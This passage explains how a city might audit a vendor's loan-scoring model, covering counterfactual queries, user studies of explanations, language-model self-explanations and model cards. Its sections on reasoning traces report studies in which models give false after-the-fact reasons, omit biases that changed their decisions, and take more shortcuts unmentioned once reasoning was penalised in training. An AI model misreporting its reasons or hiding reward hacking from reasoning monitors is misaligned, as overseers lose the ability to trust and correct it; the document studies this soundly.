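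Three queries would give a rougher answer if the vendor could guarantee that the score never changes by more than 0.02 per $1,000. The city would test $22,000, $26,000 and $30,000. Every income in the range is within $2,000 of one of these or of the applicant's own, so if all three scores are still 0.38, no income in the range changes the score by more than 0.04. But a tree ensemble's score can jump wherever a tree splits, so the vendor probably could not give this guarantee and the city would need all 120 queries.

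Testing changes to several features together soon requires many queries. Adding five possible values for missed payments raises the number of combinations to 605, including the applicant's present one. Ten features with ten values each have ten billion combinations. Random sampling can reduce the number of queries needed when the model's output cannot change abruptly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random queries would probably be enough to detect a 1% change in the output when ten features can each move by 5%. However, their formula does not account for effects at the edge of the range. If the effect peaks where all ten features are at their limits, the same method could need about 22 million queries.

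In the experiments on tabular data, querying the model directly about one feature at a time established the correct answer about recourse with 20 queries per feature, while SHAP used roughly 50,000 model evaluations per case and did little better than guessing. The city can't query the model, but the vendor can. KernelSHAP requires the same access, so a vendor that can produce a KernelSHAP chart can also run the 120 queries.

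Some changed records may be unlike any real applicant's, so the model's response to them may be of little interest. The results also apply only to this applicant and to the features that someone thought to vary.

### Flaws nobody thought to test for

Explanations might still prompt questions that nobody had thought to ask, as LIME's did with the snow behind the wolves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image models with planted flaws. For one model, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so the network learned to associate the tag with that age group. Other networks learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed if adding the planted signal to other images switched its answer to the linked class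 more than 85% of the time.

When the tag was in the image, maps of the flawed networks usually highlighted it, but maps of normal networks often did too. On dog photographs, the researchers compared plain gradient maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The average similarity was 0.71 for flawed networks and 0.76 for normal ones, so a highlighted tag was not evidence of a flaw. The methods also worked poorly for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

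The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows median ratings on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What people saw | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
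|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. This seems slightly too harsh, because all three kinds of explanation lowered the median rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference from the group without explanations. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so people became less keen on the flawed model without rejecting it. Only those who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected it. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user names, so someone has to suspect the tag before TCAV can test for it.

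*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown signals, and proposes a way to compare explanation methods on this task. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On images without the tag, three of the four attribution methods produced maps that were only weakly similar between flawed and normal networks, so the maps contained some evidence of the flaw. However, a buyer with only one model has no normal network to compare it with.

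People use attributions better when they know what to look for. In a small study of hate-speech classifiers in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), people rated how far a prediction seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes. With some attribution methods, their ratings closely matched the bias.

### Newer studies of users

Even a fully correct explanation may not let people predict what a model will do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people line charts with highlighted regions and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each chart. The researchers had designed the classifier, so they could set the overlap between the highlighted region and the region that mattered to the classification at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback.

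Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. It was no lower at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with complete overlap, only some participants predicted well above chance, and a few who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. The charts were artificial, to prevent people from relying on what they already knew. A loan officer would have background knowledge, which might help with prediction but could also make a wrong explanation look plausible.

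Vendors can now have a language model turn a SHAP chart into prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested such texts on forecasts of a household's electricity use, with two language models standing in for human readers. The texts did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, including predicting how the forecast would respond to a changed feature. They raised the readers' stated confidence, and a control with uninformative text showed that the presence of text, rather than its content, caused the increase. With the texts, the readers were also worse at noticing when a forecast was unreliable because the input was unusual. This is only indirect evidence about people, and the same two language models had written the texts.

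Two studies of biased models seem at first to conflict. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested five ways of displaying explanations, including SHAP and LIME, on non-experts. The better people understood a display, the more bias they saw in the model and the less they trusted it. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, found that giving people more information made them trust a biased model more.

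The difference probably lies in what the information was about. Correll and colleagues' model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. They divided 83 people into three groups. The first saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this, plus details of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's grades and other features. All the information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender. The third group agreed with 82.6% of the predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other two, and with 89.3% of the model's mistakes, compared with 75.3%. In the first group, 12 of 28 people raised a concern about race or gender, and fewer did in the other two groups, but nobody worked out exactly what the model was using.

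The model's accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% that predicting a pass for everybody would have scored. Correll and colleagues had deliberately left out feature-importance scores, which would have exposed the model. If the city just asks its vendor for more information, the vendor can also omit what is revealing and still send only true statements. The city would do better to ask for a specific comparison, such as the scores of the same 200 applicants before and after changing only their recorded sex.

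## Explanations that language models give of themselves

The fund's scoring model takes a fixed list of features and returns one number. Suppose the fund also uses a language model that reads the letter submitted with each application and writes a few paragraphs recommending approval or refusal. The vendor could explain a recommendation with an attribution score for each word of the letter, or pass on the reasons the language model wrote.

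### Word scores for a long answer

SHAP and LIME explain a single number, whereas a written recommendation is text. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the letter and everything it has written so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. An attribution can explain one of these probabilities. Attributing every word of a 300-word recommendation to the words of a 500-word letter would require 150,000 scores, counting one token per word and leaving out the influence of the recommendation's earlier words on its later ones.

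To get one score per word of the letter, the analyst must choose a number to represent the whole recommendation. The number could be the probability that the model writes exactly that text. But if deleting "sadly" from the letter leads the model to write "decline" instead of "refuse", this probability drops and "sadly" gets a high score, although the recommendation is the same. It could instead be the probability of "refuse" at the point where the verdict comes, but then the scores would explain only one word out of 300. If the model gives its reasons first, the verdict may also depend mostly on those reasons, which are not in the letter.

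Researchers can avoid the difficulty by testing language models that only classify text. Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, applied LIME, SHAP and four other methods to five such models, which classified film reviews and tweets by sentiment. LIME scored highest on "human-reasoning agreement", reaching 0.97 out of 1 on one model. This score measures how closely the explanation's ranking of the words matches a ranking by people, so it reflects plausibility, not faithfulness.

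El Kacemi and colleagues measured the faithfulness of SHAP explanations for a language model that classifies human rights judgments. They added a training penalty meant to remove stereotypes. Accuracy and the disparities between groups stayed about the same, but in all five training runs the words that SHAP ranked highest became worse at reproducing the model's prediction on their own.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

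A language model can explain an answer it has already given. Unlike a SHAP chart, this explanation comes from the model itself, but it is still post-hoc because the answer cannot depend on it. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer and generate the answer partly from that text. Vendors may present either kind of text to a buyer as the model's reasons.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether a model's reasoning affects its answer and whether the model reports that effect. They asked three models for 50 lists that almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a reason for leaving that item out into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. Some reasons were extreme, such as a hatred of humans,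 and others were mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Afterwards they asked the model why it had not mentioned the item.

| Model | Lists with the item, nothing inserted | Lists with the item, extreme / mild reason | Explanations that gave the inserted reason, extreme / mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
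| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

The reasoning clearly affected the answers, but the later explanations usually gave another reason, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues report a follow-up for every insertion, apparently including cases where the list still contained the item. If so, the rate for DeepSeek-R1 with mild reasons could be as high as 63% when counting only the lists that changed. The rates for extreme reasons would hardly change.

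A model's reasoning can affect its answer and still leave out other things that affected it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a sign that the user preferred a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Young's separate keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. The 87.5% figure is close to the best model's rate on the main measure, so the search probably counted some passing mentions as acknowledgements. The gap between reasoning and answer is still large, and buyers of closed models often see only the answer.

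### Predicting the answer to a nearby question

These experiments check whether an explanation mentions a cause the researchers planted. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether reading the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do.

1. A model reads a short profile, such as a patient's age and symptoms, answers a yes-or-no question about it and explains the answer.
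2. The researchers pick another profile from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. An observer, which is another language model, sees the first profile and answer and predicts the first model's answer to the second profile. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers put the second profile to the first model and check both predictions.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of profiles from seven datasets about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five models served as observers. Explanations improved the observers' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Because an observer that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, the researchers also calculate a normalised gain:

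(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The normalised gain is the share of an observer's prediction errors that the explanation corrects. If an observer goes from 70 correct predictions in 100 to 80, the explanation has corrected 10 of 30 errors, a gain of 33%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The result held when the observers read the model's reasoning instead of its explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a related test that included human readers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

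An explanation could help an observer even if it doesn't draw on any knowledge of the model's workings. Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping each explanation for one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models). They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making, which seems reasonable. But explanations from a different model, which had only the question and the answer to work from, still produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Much of what helped the observers was probably general knowledge, such as which symptoms point to heart disease.

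Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The smallest models had the highest rate, and the larger ones had rates of roughly 6% to 9%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

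Mayne and colleagues stress that their results are averages and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations did not improve predictions or made them worse. The normalised gain averaged 42.8% on the diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. The main tests used yes-or-no questions about tabular data, and extending them to free text, such as the fund's recommendations, remains an open problem. The models also had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons.

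### Factors that the reasoning leaves out

The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from decisions much like the fund's. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for factors that changed a model's decisions but rarely appeared among its reasons. A language model read 30 applications and proposed factors that might matter. The researchers then compared the tested model's decisions on two versions of each application, one written to bring out the factor and one to remove it. They counted a factor as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Even a remark that the factor was irrelevant counted as citing it.

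One study tested seven models, all designed in 2025 or earlier, on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. On the loans, five models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without citing sex. Three favoured applicants with better English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. For one pair of applications with identical finances, its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as decisive when it refused one loan and as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved the other.

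The rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended factor, although the researchers discarded 42% of the candidate factors after a quality check. Some of the remaining factors may also be legitimate grounds for a decision. The method seems sound, since it detected 34 of the 40 secret biases that the researchers instructed a model to apply, one at a time.

Mayne and colleagues object that tests with planted hints will stop working as models learn to ignore the hints. This objection does not apply to Arcuschin and colleagues, whose factors are ordinary details of an application. The two papers also measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Suppose the fund's language model decides mainly on debts and income, and its explanation says so, but changing an applicant's religion reverses 4 decisions in 100. An observer who trusted the explanation would expect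 religion to make no difference, and would be right 96 times out of 100. The explanation would be a very good guide to the model's decisions in general, but it would omit the effect of religion, which a discrimination inquiry would need to find.

On the income data, Mayne and colleagues found that highly misleading explanations were no more common when a person's sex or race changed. This is mildly reassuring, but an explanation counts as highly misleading only if all five observers are wrong, so an effect of a few points would be hard to detect.

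### How much silence proves

A model's written reasoning can be very useful evidence about the things it does mention. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch cheating on programming tasks far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. Developers can weaken this evidence without meaning to.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way to get a high grade without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts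 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly thought the penalty was working.

This was one small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the amount of open discussion stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

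The likelihood ratio measures how such a change affects the evidence. Suppose the city thinks a factor is as likely to have influenced an answer as not, and then finds that the text doesn't mention it. If the text never mentions factors that had no influence, the ratio in favour of no influence is 1 divided by the share of real influences that the text leaves out.

| Text and factor | Share left out | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance that the factor had no influence |
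|---|---|---|---|
| Religion in Claude Sonnet 4's loan reasoning (Arcuschin and colleagues) | 87.6% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Hints in answers shown to users (Young) | 71.4% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Hints in reasoning (Young) | 12.5% | 8.0 | 89% |
| Shortcuts in reasoning, start of the run (Google) | 11.2% | 8.9 | 90% |
| Shortcuts in reasoning, end of the run (Google) | 36.4% | 2.7 | 73% |

The rates come from different models and tasks, so the rows are only illustrations. But when the loan reasoning didn't mention religion, that was almost no evidence that religion had no effect, even though leaving out a hint could be fairly good evidence that the hint had no effect. A buyer who knows how often a model's reasoning mentions hints cannot assume that it mentions religion as often. To learn whether religion affects the fund's recommendations, the city would have to change the religion in a sample of letters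 and compare the resulting recommendations.

Training on the reasoning text makes it harder to interpret when the text doesn't mention something, because the buyer would need to know how the training had changed the share of things left out. Some models may also control what they write in their reasoning better than others. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's.

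Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's. It warns that later models could partly inherit the distorted reasoning if developers use the affected models to start their training. The city could ask its vendor whether any training rewarded or penalised the text of the model's reasoning. The vendor might honestly answer no and be wrong, particularly if it built its product on another company's model.

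## What model cards state and what they leave out

The loan model's card, as described so far, gives only an intended use, an accuracy figure and a comparison of men and women. A card in the form Mitchell and colleagues proposed would contain much more.

### The nine sections of a card

Mitchell and colleagues divided the card into nine sections with suggested prompts for each, and expected developers to adapt the list to the model and its readers. A short card for the loan model might look like this (the details are invented):

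| Section | What the developer should give | Entry for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Version 3.2, March 2026; 300 decision trees |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, uses out of scope | Scoring consumer loan applications; not for business loans |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | Sex, age and income may matter; tested by sex only |
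| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.50 |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preparation | 10,000 past applications to commercial lenders; average income $30,000 |
| Training data | The same detail if possible, otherwise the basic make-up | Proprietary; half men, half women |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | 84% overall; 85% for men, 83% for women |
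| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | Reviewed for fairness |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the tests, further tests needed | No separate results for incomes below $20,000 |

The "Factors" section covers anything that might affect how well the model works, including equipment such as cameras and conditions such as lighting. The developer lists the factors that probably matter and the factors it tested, and explains any difference between the two lists. On the loan card, age and income appear on only one of the lists.

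Mitchell and colleagues want results for combinations of factors because results for each factor alone can hide a problem. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were all white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were all men.

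### Data cards, system cards and evaluation reports

According to *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a data card should describe what a dataset contains, why and how it was collected, and what uses it is meant for. A data card for the vendor's 10,000 applications could show the city which lenders they came from, but not how the model scores them.

A system card covers a whole deployed system or a large general-purpose model. For the loan fund, it would also cover the 0.50 threshold and the staff who work with the score. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, complain that many system cards are either too general to act on or impossible for outside auditors to understand.

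An evaluation report gives a full account of one set of tests, including the cases, the procedure and all the results. A model card usually only summarises such tests.

In practice these labels overlap. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that documentation standards have grown from model and data cards into comprehensive system cards. The documents have also grown longer. Mitchell and colleagues proposed one to two pages, but Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that summarises the cards of 28 leading models, appears to list the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words.

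### Four kinds of claim

Some statements on a model card describe how the developer made the model, and most of these reveal very little about its behaviour. A model described as an ensemble of 300 decision trees, for example, could treat applicants in almost any way. A complete list of inputs, however, can rule out some behaviour, because a model that does not receive an applicant's religion cannot respond to it directly.

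Test results record a model's actual behaviour, but only on the cases tested. With 10,000 test applications, chance alone would rarely move the 84% figure by more than 0.7 percentage points. The main doubt is whether the result also holds for the city's applicants.

A statement of intended use describes the developer's purpose, so a card that lists consumer lending does not show that the model is good at it. A statement of what the model should not be used for is more informative, because a vendor probably has a reason for narrowing the market for its own product. For example, Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for a toxic-comment classifier excludes fully automated moderation, so a website's owner would still need human moderators.

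Assurances such as "reviewed for fairness" state a conclusion but report no results. They are evidence only if vendors of biased models are less likely to write them, and any vendor can write one. Vague warnings have the same weakness. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) criticises cards that warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or observed failure. Such a warning applies to nearly every language model, so it does not help a buyer choose between them.

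### From a test score to behaviour in use

To conclude from the 84% that the model will work well for the fund, the city has to assume four things:

1. The vendor tested the same version that it supplied.
2. The test cases resemble the city's applicants.
3. The metric measures what matters to the city.
4. The vendor did not leave out unfavourable results.

A model card's results may not apply to other versions of the model. In Mitchell and colleagues' card for a toxicity classifier, version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated such comments much more evenly. Version 5's results would badly mislead a website still running version 1. Changes can also make a model worse. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry study in which some fine-tuned models (models trained further for a new purpose) were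 21 times more likely than the original to produce toxic content. Mamirov and colleagues report that developers rarely update a card after a major change to the model.

The other sample card describes a smile classifier. Its developers trained and tested it on photographs of celebrities, so its error rates may not apply to ordinary snapshots. The difference can be large, as with the chest X-ray networks that lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

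Suppose the loan model is 90% accurate for applicants earning at least $20,000 and 60% accurate for those earning less. If 80% of the test cases are higher earners, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. If only 20% of the city's applicants are higher earners, accuracy for the city is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. The card would correctly report the test result, but the fund, using the same model, would make mistakes on 34% of applicants, more than twice the 16% in the test.

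The people who labelled the celebrity photographs judged whether a face was smiling, not how the person felt, and the card includes a warning against using the classifier to detect emotions. A shop that used it to measure customer satisfaction would be measuring the wrong thing even if the classifier made no mistakes. Accuracy is also a doubtful measure for a hardship fund, because it counts all errors equally. Of 100 applicants, one model might refuse 16 who would have repaid, while another might lend to 16 who would not. Both are 84% accurate, but the first denies loans to people the fund is supposed to help. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each type of error and explaining which ones the developer tried hardest to avoid.

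Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who document generative models on open platforms. One, at a start-up selling efficient models, admitted to limiting the information about bias in its model card. Another asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Some could have run safety tests but preferred to spend the time on figures that would help sell the model. When a card omits a test result, readers can't tell whether the developers never ran the test or left out an embarrassing result.

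If the four assumptions were independent and the city gave each a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%. A good card helps with three of them by giving the version, describing the test data and defining the metrics, but the city cannot tell from the card what the developer left out.

### How complete the cards are

The largest study of model card completeness, *What's documented in AI?*, is now mainly of historical interest. It covers Hugging Face as of October 2022, when the site hosted 74,970 models. Fewer than half had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to find which sections the developers had filled in.

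| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even among model cards with an evaluation section, the researchers found performance results in only 26.9%. They classified the text sentence by sentence, so they may have missed figures in tables. The results they found were usually averages over a whole test set, which can hide errors concentrated in one group.

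Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 Hugging Face cards three years later and found much more. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety tests and about 60% mentioned bias, though often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how someone could understand the model's workings. The increase may not be entirely due to better cards, because Mamirov and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 100 cards, and they counted topics, whereas the older study looked for sections. They also found no common layout. Across these cards and the documentation of five leading models, they counted 947 different section names, 97 of them for information about usage, so a keyword search could easily miss some of it.

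Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most downloaded open-weight models in January 2026. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify the models. Nearly all the models (99.6%) had a card, and 75.2% of the cards contained safety-related terms. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model. Many cards also did not disclose whether the developer had trained the model on another model's outputs, so a buyer could not tell where the model's behaviour came from.

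Among these 500, the number of downloads predicted almost nothing about how thoroughly a card covered such matters, and the developer's identity was a better predictor. The older study found that the most popular models had fuller cards, but it compared them with all models on the site, including thousands that hardly anyone used. For a buyer choosing among well-known models, popularity is probably not a sign of good documentation.

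Chae and colleagues argue that even a better model card would not be enough, because a card can inform users but cannot forbid a use or settle who is responsible for harm. They want developers to add a standard use policy and a licence that enforces it. Many developers now use permissive software licences such as Apache 2.0, which give users such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses may have no legal force.

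### How developers decide what to write

The interviews by Tang and colleagues help explain why cards cover architecture more fully than bias. Developers were unsure what they could measure and tended to report whatever was easiest. One chose a well-known test of bias in images of faces because it was simple to run and other developers had used it. The same developer left out hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) because few companies reported them. Another considered bias and toxicity "way too hard" to document, although researchers have ways of measuring them.

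Some developers withheld details for legal or commercial reasons. Those who had trained on copyrighted material might give the size of a dataset but not its contents, and companies worried about helping competitors. Others doubted that anyone read the ethical sections. One team had removed the work of people who opted out of its training data and had tried to provoke its model into harmful behaviour, but it got no positive feedback on the part of the card that described these steps.

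Developers also disagreed about whose job it was to document risks. Those who adapted an existing model could say the job belonged to its original developer or to the company that would deploy the adapted model. If each party expects another to test for bias, the buyer may get several model cards with no bias results.

These were only 17 people, all in the United States or Europe, and most adapted open models. A vendor selling a closed scoring model works under different conditions but has at least as much reason to hide weaknesses.

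A card that looks complete is also easy to produce. For the 2022 study, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each. Language models can now do most of the writing. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, generated cards for 48 models from their papers and files, and 54% of the cards contained no errors. The section on caveats and recommendations was among the least similar to the human-written version. Zhang and colleagues found a trade-off in such systems between filling in more fields and staying faithful to the source. Neither a person nor a language model can supply the result of a test that nobody ran, so a full card is weak evidence of thorough testing.

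### What the largest developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their main general-purpose model, in model cards or anywhere else. For the third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, checked 13 companies against 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Several indicators bear directly on the four assumptions behind a test score:

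| Information | Companies that disclose it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test data | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |

The zero matters because a model may have seen the test questions, and even the answers, during training. Its score would then overstate how well it handles new questions. The difference between 12 and 4 also fits what developers told Tang and colleagues. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits. At least six of the companies had no published system for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for customers to know which model they are using.

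The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, kept nine unchanged and made several stricter. They also added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* acknowledges the change in criteria but still concludes that individual companies have become much less open, with Meta falling from 60 to 31. Some of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

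The scores also partly reflect how much effort each company put into the exercise. Seven companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, and the researchers compiled the other six. After companies saw their provisional scores and responded, the average rose by almost ten points.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose more about how they built their models. The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four such companies averaged around five times as many points in this area as the rest. IBM earned every available point, but the other three still averaged roughly four times as many as the rest. This is mildly encouraging for a city buying from a vendor of this kind.

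A completeness score depends heavily on what the scorers choose to count. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the best providers, at about 80%, in the same month that Wan and colleagues' Index put it joint last. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their marks to safety tests and critical risks, which xAI's documents discuss at length. The Index gives a third of its points to areas such as training data and computing power, where xAI discloses almost nothing. The two teams also reviewed different versions of xAI's model, Grok. Both scores measure whether information is available, not whether it is true.

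### What cards were meant to do

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards to help readers compare models and make their own decisions, and never claimed that a card could certify a model. They wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)", and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They presented cards as one tool among many, alongside outside audits, deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and better ways for users to report problems.

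An incomplete model card can still help a buyer judge whether a model suits their needs. The smile classifier's card shows that its developers tested it on celebrities and had no data on skin type, which is enough to make a careful buyer look elsewhere or ask for more tests. Such admissions are also among the most credible statements on a card, because a developer has little reason to invent a weakness.

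This defence assumes that readers have the time and knowledge to use what they are given. One developer told Tang and colleagues in an interview that even ordinary model cards were too long to be worth reading, and few buyers will read 28,000 words. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to seek remedies, but someone whose application has been refused may lack the time or knowledge to do so.

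The most useful line on the loan model's card is probably the caveat that it gives no separate results for incomes below $20,000. Most of the city's applicants earn less than that, so the city should ask the vendor for accuracy by income band. If it knew that accuracy was 90% above $20,000 and 60% below, the city could use its own records of who applies to work out, before signing a contract, that overall accuracy for its applicants would be 66%.

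## Whether the claims in model cards hold up

If the vendor sends the city accuracy figures for each income band, the card will be more complete, but the new figures could be wrong. The completeness studies only counted the topics that cards cover. Checking a card's figures requires comparing them with results that the developer did not produce. Some statements, such as the safety warnings that Chae and colleagues criticised, are too vague to check this way.

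The vendor could have made up the 84%, or measured it honestly but with data or definitions that make the model look better than it will be in use. The best-documented case of a misleading figure may have involved no dishonesty.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although its formula was proprietary. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

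Wong and colleagues checked this figure at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They identified sepsis cases among 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, using criteria from US health agencies. The scores the model had given before sepsis began had an AUC of 0.63. The table shows the results for an alert at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range.

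| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, but they made up only 7% of sepsis cases.

Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning a hospital does before it uses the model. A different threshold would change the table. A lower one, for instance, would catch more cases but also produce more false alerts. But the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so tuning the threshold cannot explain the gap between 0.63 and 0.76.

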